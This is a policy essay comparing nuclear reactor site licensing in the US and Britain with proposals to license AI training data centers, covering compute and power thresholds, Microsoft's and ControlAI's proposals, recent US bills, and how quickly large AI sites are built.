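# Licensing AI training data centers as reactor sites are licensed

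## What a reactor site license controls, and why a training cluster resembles one

Nuclear regulators control power reactors largely through licenses. A license permits one named operator to build or run a reactor at one site, and sets conditions on how the operator fences the site, builds the plant, keeps records and shuts the plant down. Some researchers and policy groups have proposed a similar license for the data centers where companies train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models.

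An AI model has no fixed site to license, because it is software. A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on suitable hardware elsewhere. Training is easier to tie to a site, because companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings with very large power supplies that few companies can afford. The proposals therefore license the building and its operator. How much control this gives depends on what makes site licensing work for reactors, and on how much of that a data center shares.

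### The American sequence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, starts by assessing the site. Its main siting criteria are in Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under *Evaluation Factors for Stationary Power Reactor Site Applications* (1996), the NRC considers how many people live near a proposed site, which airports, dams, and chemical or military facilities are nearby, and what earthquakes, floods and weather the plant would have to withstand. The applicant must also show that radioactive releases would disperse well enough there to keep doses within limits.

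Every reactor site needs an exclusion area, which the operator controls, and around it a low population zone, whose residents the authorities could protect in an accident. The nearest densely populated center must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of that zone. If the zone ends three miles out, the center must be at least four miles away. Whether a reactor meets this requirement therefore depends partly on where it is built.

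Part 50 and Part 52 are two of the three routes to permission to build and operate a reactor. Part 50, the traditional route, requires a construction permit and then an operating license. Part 52 merges these into a combined license and also lets an applicant settle some questions early, through an early site permit for the location or a design certification for the reactor. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a trade-press article in POWER, describes both routes.

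Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the two older parts suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type that makes up the current fleet, and that many advanced designs do not fit them. Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use the older parts. For siting, the Code of Federal Regulations lets a Part 53 applicant either keep the distance rule or ask the NRC to accept the specific site after weighing the risks to society against the benefits, so even the more flexible option is a judgment about one site.

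Some of this may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 further measures that would amend Parts 50, 52, 53 and 100, among others, and would change the siting criteria and the legal definition of "construction". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

The licensing sequence is slow even after recent efforts to speed it up. New hearing rules, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* summarizes, usually allow 18 months for contested construction permits and operating licenses, and 12 months for simpler matters such as early site permits. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC now accepts test data from federal demonstration reactors to shorten its reviews. Licensing also depends on experienced staff, and Commissioner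 Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had been losing its most senior people.

### The British site license

Great Britain has the clearest case of a license that attaches to a site. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor on a site without a current license. The license goes to a named company for a defined site and lists the installations the company may have there, according to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants from the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The regulator's map shows about three dozen licensed sites, including working power stations, submarine yards and old reactors being demolished.

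The license has no expiry date, and its holder cannot transfer it. A company that wants to take over a site must apply for its own license. If the existing operator wants to extend the site boundary or add a kind of installation the license does not cover, the regulator grants a new license and revokes the old one. The applicant also needs secure rights to the land. A power reactor may run for 60 years or more, and decommissioning takes decades after that, so the regulator may ask for tenure of several hundred years.

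Much of the regulator's assessment concerns the company. The applicant must have enough in-house expertise to understand the reactor's design and judge contractors' work. If a larger group owns the applicant, the applicant must still be the "controlling mind" on the site. The company must also report any change in ownership of 5 percent or more within ten days of learning of it. These rules are meant to ensure that the firm holding the license is the one making the decisions.

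An operator can clear the ground without a license but needs one to build and start the reactor. The regulator also sets hold points, where work stops until the regulator gives permission to continue. Typical hold points are the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, the arrival of nuclear fuel, and first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Before each, the operator submits a safety case, a documented argument that the next stage is safe.

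Every license also carries a set of standard conditions, normally 36. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) prints them in full, and several depend on the site being a bounded piece of land:

- Condition 2: the operator marks the boundary with fences or other suitable means and keeps unauthorized people out.
- Condition 4: nuclear material comes onto the site only under adequate arrangements, parts of which the regulator can require the operator to submit for approval.
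- Condition 16: the operator gives the regulator a plan that shows every building and plant that might affect safety, and updates it when anything relevant changes.
- Condition 19: where the regulator so specifies, construction proceeds from one stage to the next only with its consent.
- Condition 25: the operator records the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site.
- Condition 31: the operator shuts down any plant, operation or process when the regulator directs it to, and does not restart without consent.

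The ban on restarting in Condition 31 matters as much as the order to stop, because without it an operator could comply for a day and then resume. The regulator also assigns safety and security inspectors to each site. Their oversight normally continues after the reactor has closed, until nothing on the land poses a danger from radiation.

The Act also exempts reactors that form part of a vehicle, ship or aircraft from site licensing. The exemption matters to any attempt to borrow the model, because a site license suits an installation that stays in one place. Separation is less of an obstacle when installations are close together, because the regulator can treat them as a single site, for example when only a public road divides them.

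### Six site properties

The American and British rules rely on the same features to make this possible, though no statute lists them. Six of these features, the "six site properties", matter for the comparison with data centers.

1. The activity needs a special facility. A utility cannot produce nuclear power in a rented warehouse; it needs a reactor, with shielding, cooling and fuel that have few other uses.
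2. The facility is fixed and slow to build. A regulator can place hold points at first concrete, fuel delivery and first criticality because long stretches of work separate them and the plant cannot move in the meantime.
3. The facility is visible. A power reactor has large buildings, a cooling system and transmission lines, and an operator could hardly build one without the authorities noticing.
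4. The hazard is located there. The radioactive material sits inside the fence, which is why distance from the nearest town protects people.
5. Inspectors can tell what the operator does there. They can read the reactor's power level, check the fuel and compare both with the operator's records.
6. Closing the facility ends the activity. When the operator shuts the reactor down, the chain reaction stops, and the operator cannot resume it the next day at another address.

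A regulator can step in before an activity begins only if the activity needs a facility that takes time to build and is hard to hide. Once the activity has begun, control depends on the hazard staying at the site, on inspectors understanding what they see, and on a shutdown that lasts. A facility might meet the first conditions well and the later ones poorly, in which case a license would give the regulator strong control at the planning stage but weak control afterward.

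The fit is imperfect even for reactors. Shutting a plant down leaves spent fuel that stays dangerous for a very long time, so the British operator remains responsible after the plant stops generating power.

### Training runs and training clusters

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model's weights start at arbitrary values. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, often text in which the model must predict the next word. It then measures the error in the predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats these steps an enormous number of times over weeks or months.

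A training cluster is a set of AI chips with networking fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips because a single chip would take far too long. The chips usually pool their adjustments to the model after each step, before starting the next, so slow connections would leave them idle much of the time. A training cluster is the nearest thing in AI to a reactor because it is a large, costly installation whose parts are useful for this purpose because they have been assembled.

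Two units describe the computing, and their names are easy to confuse. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, so a training run has a total in FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. The difference is that between the megawatt-hours a power station has generated and the megawatts it can deliver. The two are linked as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

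The H100, an Nvidia chip used as a unit for measuring computing capacity, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of its rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would need 900 days to do the same amount of computation.

For licensing, a cluster's computing rate is a property of the building, and an official can work out its FLOP/s from the installed chips before anyone has trained anything. The total number of operations in a training run depends on what the operator then does, and for how long. Early rules used the total. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) cites two examples, whose thresholds do not refer to a place. A US executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties above 10^26 operations,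 and the European Union's AI Act sets extra duties above 10^25. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Inference means running a model after training, for instance to answer users' questions. It often uses the same kinds of chips as training, so a data center with these chips may be doing either. One outward difference, according to Heim and colleagues, is that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data from on-site storage. This difference has weakened because developers now train models partly by having them produce many attempts at a task and rewarding the good ones, which requires a lot of inference during training.

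### The 2024 case for governing AI through hardware

The best-known version of the argument that governments can regulate AI through computing hardware is in a 2024 report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors. The report starts from the link between computing and capability. Over the preceding 13 years, the computation used for leading AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million, or about 28 doublings, and models had improved predictably as it grew. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and some of their co-authors, summarizes the report's four reasons for thinking that governments can regulate computing power.

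Training an advanced system took tens of thousands of advanced chips, usually concentrated in data centers that draw a lot of power. The hardware is detectable because nobody could buy or run so many chips inconspicuously. This is the argument's closest parallel to a reactor site, since it supports the claims that training needs a special facility and that such a facility is visible.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that a government can keep chips from a user or take them away. Heim and colleagues contrast this with data, algorithms and models, which are much harder to restrict. The contrast is a good reason to regulate chips, but it also exposes a gap in the comparison with reactors. During a training run, the developer depends on hardware that the authorities can reach. Once the run ends, the developer has a model, which is hard to restrict, so the argument does not show that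 the hazard stays on the site.

The third reason is that officials can quantify computing power by counting chips, rating their speed and measuring the links between them. An inspector can use these measurements to learn what a cluster is able to do. Finding out whether it is training a frontier model, serving customers or simulating the weather is harder and takes more than a count of chips.

Finally, few companies supply the hardware. Several steps in chip production, including design and making fabrication equipment, each had only a handful of firms in 2024, and often just one. This concentration is a feature of the supply chain rather than the site, and it offers a point of control before the chips reach any building, much as nuclear material accounting follows fuel from one plant to the next.

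Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several of them worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect, and that they had examined many of the mechanisms only briefly. They also warn that intrusive controls could expose private data and concentrate power, and they would limit the rules to the largest computing resources. They think permission should be required in advance only where the harm could be too great for anyone to pay for afterwards. Reactor licensing follows similar reasoning. Britain makes operators insure against nuclear accidents, but it still requires them to get permission before they build.

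Controls on hardware may become less effective with time, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the computation and cost needed for any given capability. Reactor regulators don't have this problem, because physics sets the minimum amount of fuel a chain reaction needs. Heim and colleagues argue that a few developers with the most hardware will still produce the most capable models at any given time, as long as more computing keeps producing better models. Their argument works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but if it comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, hardware controls would only delay it.

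Small specialized models are already a problem for a license requirement based on the number of chips. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training. At the speeds assumed above, the cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 10^23 operations in about 40 minutes, and 100 chips would need a month. A license requirement that reached down to 100 chips would cover many computer rooms where nobody is doing anything dangerous.

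## Choosing what to license and how large a cluster must be

Before it can license AI training, a government has to decide who or what needs the license. This question hardly arises for reactors, because one company usually runs the plant and decides what it does, on a single site. In AI, one company often runs the data center while another decides what to train there. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, as Microsoft explains in *Governing AI* (2023). A government could have required a license from OpenAI or Microsoft, or for the building, the training run or the finished model.

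### What the license could attach to

A developer license puts the duty on the company that decides what to train. It applies whichever data center the company uses, and it can cover matters that no inspection of a building would reveal, such as how staff test a model before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would also regulate developers, but without licensing them. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The drawback of licensing developers is that a regulator can supervise only those it knows about, and founding a new company takes far less time than building a power station.

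A run license is permission for one training run. A developer normally needs one if the run will exceed a training threshold, which is a set total number of operations. The license applies whether the developer owns or rents its chips, and it still applies if the work moves to another site. But the regulator relies on the developer to announce the run. If a developer starts without asking, an outsider can see only a busy data center, which looks much the same whatever it is computing.

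Rules for the finished model address the harm most directly, because officials can test what the model does. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), a Senate bill, would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The provider would have to enter the model in a public registry and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A provider that withheld access would get a week's notice to correct the violation, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

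Warner's bill gives officials no power to refuse a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the result a mandatory checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime". The bill also sets its deadline at 21 days before a model enters commerce, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would apparently have no deadline to meet. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a September 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, defined by the computation used to train them. Under either bill, the model already exists when officials examine it, and someone may already have copied it.

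A facility license covers a particular data center and its operator. Licensing facilities requires a size threshold, set in computing capacity or electrical power, above which a data center must have a license. The main advantage of this approach is that the government can identify the building, count the planned chips and set conditions before anyone trains a model there.

Licensing the operator alone would be simpler, since one license could cover all of a company's data centers. That would suit rules about staff competence and security, but it would not let the regulator decide on each new site separately. The British nuclear license names both a company and a site, and a facility license would do the same.

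Britain's nuclear regulator requires the licensee to be the "controlling mind" on its site. This requirement is hard to apply to a cloud company that rents out a training cluster, because the company controls physical access, the power and the machines, but its customer decides what the machines compute. Proposals for licensing data centers therefore add know-your-customer checks, which require the computing provider to verify who its customers are and to notice suspicious use. Nuclear site licensing has little need for such checks, because the licensee runs the reactor itself.

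### Microsoft's case for going "one layer deeper"

Microsoft published its blueprint on 25 May 2023, the week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license the most capable AI models. Microsoft endorsed his call and supported a new agency to run the licensing system. The blueprint divides AI into layers, with applications at the top, models in the middle and data centers at the bottom. It would rely mostly on existing law for applications and require licenses for powerful models and the data centers beneath them.

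Microsoft's blueprint proposes licensing data centers to help enforce a separate license for highly capable models. Under the model license, developers would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks, let outside experts test the model before release and pass several checkpoints. Microsoft says that to enforce this, the government would have to go "one layer deeper in the tech stack", to the data centers where companies develop and deploy these models. Highly capable models need huge amounts of computing power, specialized chips and unusual engineering, so a developer trying to avoid the model license would still have to use one of these facilities. If the operator needs a license too, the government can require it to check that its customer has a model license.

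To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning they could use only licensed data centers. A developer could build its own data center if it met the same standards.

Once licensed, the operator would have to protect models from theft and attack, exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and check who was using a model for sensitive purposes. Microsoft suggests that operators might also report any use of computing large enough to look like a major training run, so that the regulator could investigate. Of these duties, reporting most directly connects the building with the computing done inside it, but Microsoft's blueprint describes it only as "one possible approach" and gives no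 threshold for how large a use must be reported.

Microsoft also wanted AI systems that control power grids, water supplies or other critical infrastructure to run only in licensed data centers, so that the operators could step in if the application's own controls, which Microsoft calls "safety brakes", failed. These brakes are the nearest thing in the blueprint to the British regulator's power to order a shutdown, but they act on a system already in use, and the company would normally apply them itself. The blueprint has no equivalent of a hold point at first concrete. Its stated models are the licensing of telecommunications operators and banks' anti-money-laundering checks on customers.

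The blueprint is inconsistent about which activities in a data center need the license. Its chart of the proposed system refers to "training and deployment", but the text explaining the operator's license refers to facilities used for "testing or deployment", and elsewhere to those where models are "developed and deployed". A license for deployment would cover many more sites than a license for training, which would cover only a few like the one in Iowa. Microsoft notes that GPT-4 ran for customers in data centers in several countries and did not need the specialized infrastructure that had produced it.

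Microsoft doubted the measure that most later proposals adopted, the amount of computation used in training. It called computation a "tractable proxy" for a model's abilities, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last, because better algorithms would let developers do more with less computation. It preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, and suggested starting with computation and replacing it "in short order". That plan is sensible for licensing models, which officials can test, but it does not work for licensing data centers, because a building has no capabilities to test before someone has trained a model in it. A facility license has to use some physical measure of size, and the blueprint does not propose one.

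Microsoft builds and rents out large data centers, so its willingness to accept a license is some evidence that operators could tolerate the conditions. But Microsoft could also benefit from licensing, because a large company can meet expensive security standards more easily than a small rival, and requiring developers to use licensed facilities could bring it customers. The blueprint partly addresses this concern by saying that licensees need not be very large cloud companies and that developers should have several providers to choose from.

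### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* does give numbers. ControlAI campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, and it proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into regulators that issue three kinds of license.

Developers would need a training license for any run above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the European Union's AI Act also uses. To get one, a developer would submit detailed plans for managing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and check their customers. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application license, with automatic approval unless their changes made the model significantly more capable.

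ControlAI's training license is a run license, and its compute license is close to a facility license. Each covers a weakness in the other. A data center's customer checks might reveal a run whose developer failed to apply for a training license, and each large run would still need its own approval even if the data center had permission to operate.

The two thresholds are very far apart, however. The training license applies to major industrial projects, but a modest computer room with as few as about 100 H100 chips would need a compute license, even though it would take about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the compute license is meant to track hardware as well as oversee training, and tracking works better if few chips are left out. Performing 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, so a developer that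 wanted to use only unlicensed rooms would have to link more than 30 rooms. A later proposal sets its limit even lower, at 16 H100-equivalents.

ControlAI also does not say whether 10^17 FLOP/s refers to one site or to everything a cloud provider owns. It is therefore unclear whether a provider with ten chips in each of ten buildings would be treated the same as one with 100 chips in a single building. If the figure refers to everything the provider owns, the compute license is in effect an operator license, and the regulator would not necessarily decide on each data center separately.

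ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI outright, even below the thresholds, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. A safety board could order a developer to shut down a model or an application, but the plan does not mention a power to shut down a data center.

### How American rules and bills define a large data center

Several American texts define large data centers in legal language. None would create a license, but their definitions show the choices that the drafters of a licensing law would have to make.

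President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters as well as models. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the definition of such a cluster. Its machines had to be in a single data center and connected, directly or through other machines in the cluster, by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Together they had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

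The definition requires a single data center, so each cluster has an address. The networking speed separates a training cluster from a hall of servers doing mostly separate work. The definition uses theoretical maximum capacity, so the owner only has to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, and cannot avoid the rule by running them slowly. When the computer in Iowa opened in 2020, it had more than 10,000 of the most advanced chips of the time, and each of its servers had 400 gigabits per second of network capacity. Even if each of 10,000 chips had matched an H100, the cluster would have reached only a tenth of the order's capacity limit.

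Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter and include anything they planned for the following six months. Once a company no longer met the conditions, it would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* shows that Commerce kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the threshold for networking speed to 300 gigabits per second.

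The proposal only required reporting, but a licensing law could use some of its features. With six months' notice, the government would have known about some clusters before they existed. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to inspect premises as well as demand records. However, Commerce justified the reports mainly by the needs of military suppliers, and owners could use a cluster they had reported without waiting for an answer. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. The revocation of the executive order two months later removed the instruction to require these reports.

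Senator Bernie Sanders took a different approach in March 2026. His bill, S.4214, is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and it would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the United States. It treats buildings and equipment as one data center if they stand on a single site or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites, and if the same company or group owns or operates them. A data center of this kind counts as an AI data center if it passes either of two tests:

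- The operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill does not define "at scale" and sets no minimum size.
- Its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

The conditions on racks and cooling are meant to identify AI hardware by its physical effects. AI chips use a lot of electricity in a small space and get hot, so an inspector could apply the 20-megawatt test without knowing what anyone was computing. Some facilities that have nothing to do with AI would also count as AI data centers, such as a liquid-cooled supercomputer that has a large enough power supply but only simulates the weather.

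The bill creates a moratorium because no official could approve a project under it. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers and setting conditions for new data centers. One condition would let nearby communities approve or reject a project, which is the closest the bill comes to a decision about a particular site. Existing data centers could continue to operate and train models as long as nobody upgraded them. The Secretary of Energy could inspect facilities and issue subpoenas to enforce the ban.

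The sponsors' aims go well beyond electricity and water: the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the ban as a pause in the development of AI. It also reports that more than 100 local communities had adopted their own moratoriums and that 12 states were considering them. The local moratoriums already give some control over where data centers go, but a developer can try another county if one turns it away.

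Warner's S.5054, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), appeared in the same July package as his bill on frontier models. It would apply to data centers that demand at least 25 megawatts of power, whether or not they do any work on AI. Operators would report their expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening, and their actual use every year. They would also describe their backup power, and the government would publish the reports. Operators that failed to report would face fines of up to $50,000 a day for negligence and up to $100,000 for a knowing violation. The bill would not require operators to say how many chips they have or what the chips compute.

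The tax part of S.5054 has a separate definition of an "AI data center", with no minimum power demand. A facility qualifies if it has at least one graphics processor, the type of chip that AI developers use for training, and if at least 20 percent of the facility is used to develop or run AI. Its owner would lose a tax advantage unless the building had a high environmental rating. Warner's package defines buildings differently for disclosure and for tax, and defines models by their capabilities, without connecting the definitions. A company could train a model covered by S.5061 in a building covered by S.5054, and the government would have no routine way to match the model to the building.

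A bill by Senator Richard Durbin would also require reports on energy and water from sites with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill from 30 July, listed in AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would have the government survey the resources that data centers consume. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, uses a definition to speed up construction. The definition covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, whether to train models or run them.

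None of these bills is close to becoming law. The Senate sent S.4214 to its commerce committee in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors. In late July, King & Spalding thought Warner's two bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) still listed S.5061 as introduced.

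### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

These texts measure size in different units, so the table converts the sizes for comparison. It again assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a training run achieves 40 percent of the rated speed. It also assumes that each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of the site's power, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Dividing a threshold in megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts gives the number of chips.

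| Size threshold | Legal effect | H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Proposed compute license | 100 | 0.14 MW | 8 years | 79 years |
| 20 MW | Proposed moratorium (S.4214) | 14,300 | 20 MW | 20 days | 200 days |
| 25 MW | Proposed disclosure duty (S.5054) | 17,900 | 25 MW | 16 days | 160 days |
| 100 MW | Faster permitting (2025 order) | 71,400 | 100 MW | 4 days | 41 days |
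| 10^20 FLOP/s | Reporting duty, revoked (Executive Order 14110) | 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 days | 29 days |

The figures are rough. If a training run achieved 30 percent of the rated speed, every time in the table would be a third longer. But such adjustments don't matter, because the differences between the rows are far larger. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and the 2026 bills fall between them.

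A legislator could also work in reverse, choosing a training threshold and a length of time, then calculating how large a facility would have to be to reach the threshold in that time. A cluster that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days has about 32,000 H100s and uses 45 megawatts. For 10^25 operations, the figures are about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

By this measure, Executive Order 14110 set its cluster limit too high to back up its training threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could have reached that threshold in about 58 days, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster. That may have seemed acceptable because the developer had to report the model anyway. If a facility rule is meant to catch developers that don't report, the cluster limit has to be low enough to work without their reports.

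The 20-megawatt test in S.4214 would cover that cluster, since 50,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts. It would not cover a 10-megawatt site, which could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 40 days. The bill's other test would probably cover the site, as long as a court agreed that the work there was development "at scale". A test with no number can cover cases that the legislator did not foresee, but companies can't be sure in advance whether they need permission. That uncertainty would be a serious problem under a licensing law, because building without a license would normally be an offense.

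### How each kind of definition fails

A limit in megawatts is attractive because companies have to arrange a large power supply in advance, and the utility knows how much they use. But newer chips do more computation with each unit of electricity. Suppose a new chip performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and accounts for 2.8 kilowatts, twice as much computation per watt as the H100. A 20-megawatt data center with these chips would perform 10^25 operations in 10 days instead of 20. A site just below the limit could therefore double its computing capacity without needing new permission, and neither its outside appearance nor its electricity bill would change.

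A limit in FLOP/s does not have this weakness, since it applies to the computation itself, but it covers smaller facilities as chips improve. With the new chip, a data center would pass 10^20 FLOP/s with 25,000 chips and 70 megawatts, instead of 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts. Reaching ControlAI's limit would take 25 chips instead of 100, and those might fit in a few racks. Each new generation of chips would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under the rule, and the regulator would have more sites to license with the same staff. The smallest facilities needing a license would also become less like reactors, because a small room is easy to hide and quick to fit out.

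Legislators could adjust either kind of limit as chips improve. A limit in megawatts would have to come down to keep covering the same amount of computation, while a limit in FLOP/s would have to go up to keep covering the same size of building. Neither change deals with the separate problem that the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model is falling.

A limit in FLOP/s can also be ambiguous, because chips usually work faster with shorter numbers. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the executive order did not make clear which precision to use. If a chip runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 100,000 chips at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. ControlAI's plan leaves this unclear too. A licensing law could specify a precision, or count each chip's speed at the fastest precision it supports, so that an operator could not choose whichever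 one kept it below the limit.

A licensing rule must also define where one facility ends and another begins. Under the executive order, a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring data centers without reporting either, although together they would have exceeded the limit. Splitting one building's machines into two halves joined by a slower link might also have avoided reporting, since the order counted only machines joined by fast networking. S.4214 handles neighboring buildings better because it adds together connected sites under common ownership. But it leaves unclear whether campuses hundreds of miles apart count as connected if a fiber-optic cable joins them. Two companies with no common owner could also work on the same model while each stayed below 20 megawatts.

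The distinction between training and inference is the hardest to write into law. Halls for either purpose can have the same dense racks and heavy cooling, so a physical test like the one in S.4214 cannot separate them. A law could instead test how the building is used, as the tax part of S.5054 does with its 20 percent rule. King & Spalding notes that the bill gives no method for calculating the percentage. An operator could measure floor space, electricity, chips or hours of use, and might get a different percentage from each. The percentage could also change from month to month, because an operator can switch chips from serving customers to training a model by running different software.

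A licensing rule is safer if it depends on what a facility could do rather than on what its operator says it does. British law takes this approach with reactors by requiring a license to install one as well as to operate it. A data center law could likewise require a license for any cluster with enough fast, connected chips to complete a large training run within a set time, even if the operator intended to use it only to answer customers' questions. The regulator would then still have control if the operator switched to training. The drawback is that many licensed data centers would never train a frontier model, and their operators would bear the expense of a system designed mainly for the few that do.

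## Finding the sites and approving them before they are built

A size threshold helps only if the regulator learns about a project early enough to refuse it, as reactor regulators do. The largest AI data centers are about as hard to hide as reactors, but companies build them much faster, some now in less time than the NRC takes to review a reactor.

### How large the sites are and how quickly companies build them

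Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the power and computing capacity of large AI data centers. These five had the most power in late November 2026, and all of them are in the United States:

| Data center | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39 billion |
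| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | $24 billion |

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent. The cost column is IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt, the figure in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. About $26 billion of that is for servers and networking, and the other $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility connections. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, so its H100-equivalents only roughly match the 16-bit ones used so far. On the earlier assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

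Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a data center review took 18 months, the NRC's usual limit for a contested construction permit, the largest site's capacity would grow about sixfold during the review at that rate. A regulator would therefore have to judge projects by their planned size. The largest plan in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

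AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, needs around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But xAI, now called SpaceXAI, reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years.

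Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, went up almost as fast, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates each stage. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had installed 121 large chillers by September. In October, less than eight months after the clearing began, the company started its first cluster, which had about 110,000 chips. This cluster was equivalent to 278,000 H100s and could have performed 10^26 operations in about ten days. The company kept building around the working machines. By mid-June 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the roof of a third building was half finished.

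A regulator that waited for the finished site would have given the company more than a year to train frontier models there first. First concrete, one of the British hold points for reactors, would not have worked well either, because the first building was already standing. A better hold point would be the delivery of the chips, much as the British regulator stops work before nuclear fuel arrives. There is usually some time for an inspection then. When Epoch AI estimates when a site begins operating, it assumes that companies spend 150 days after the roof is finished fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

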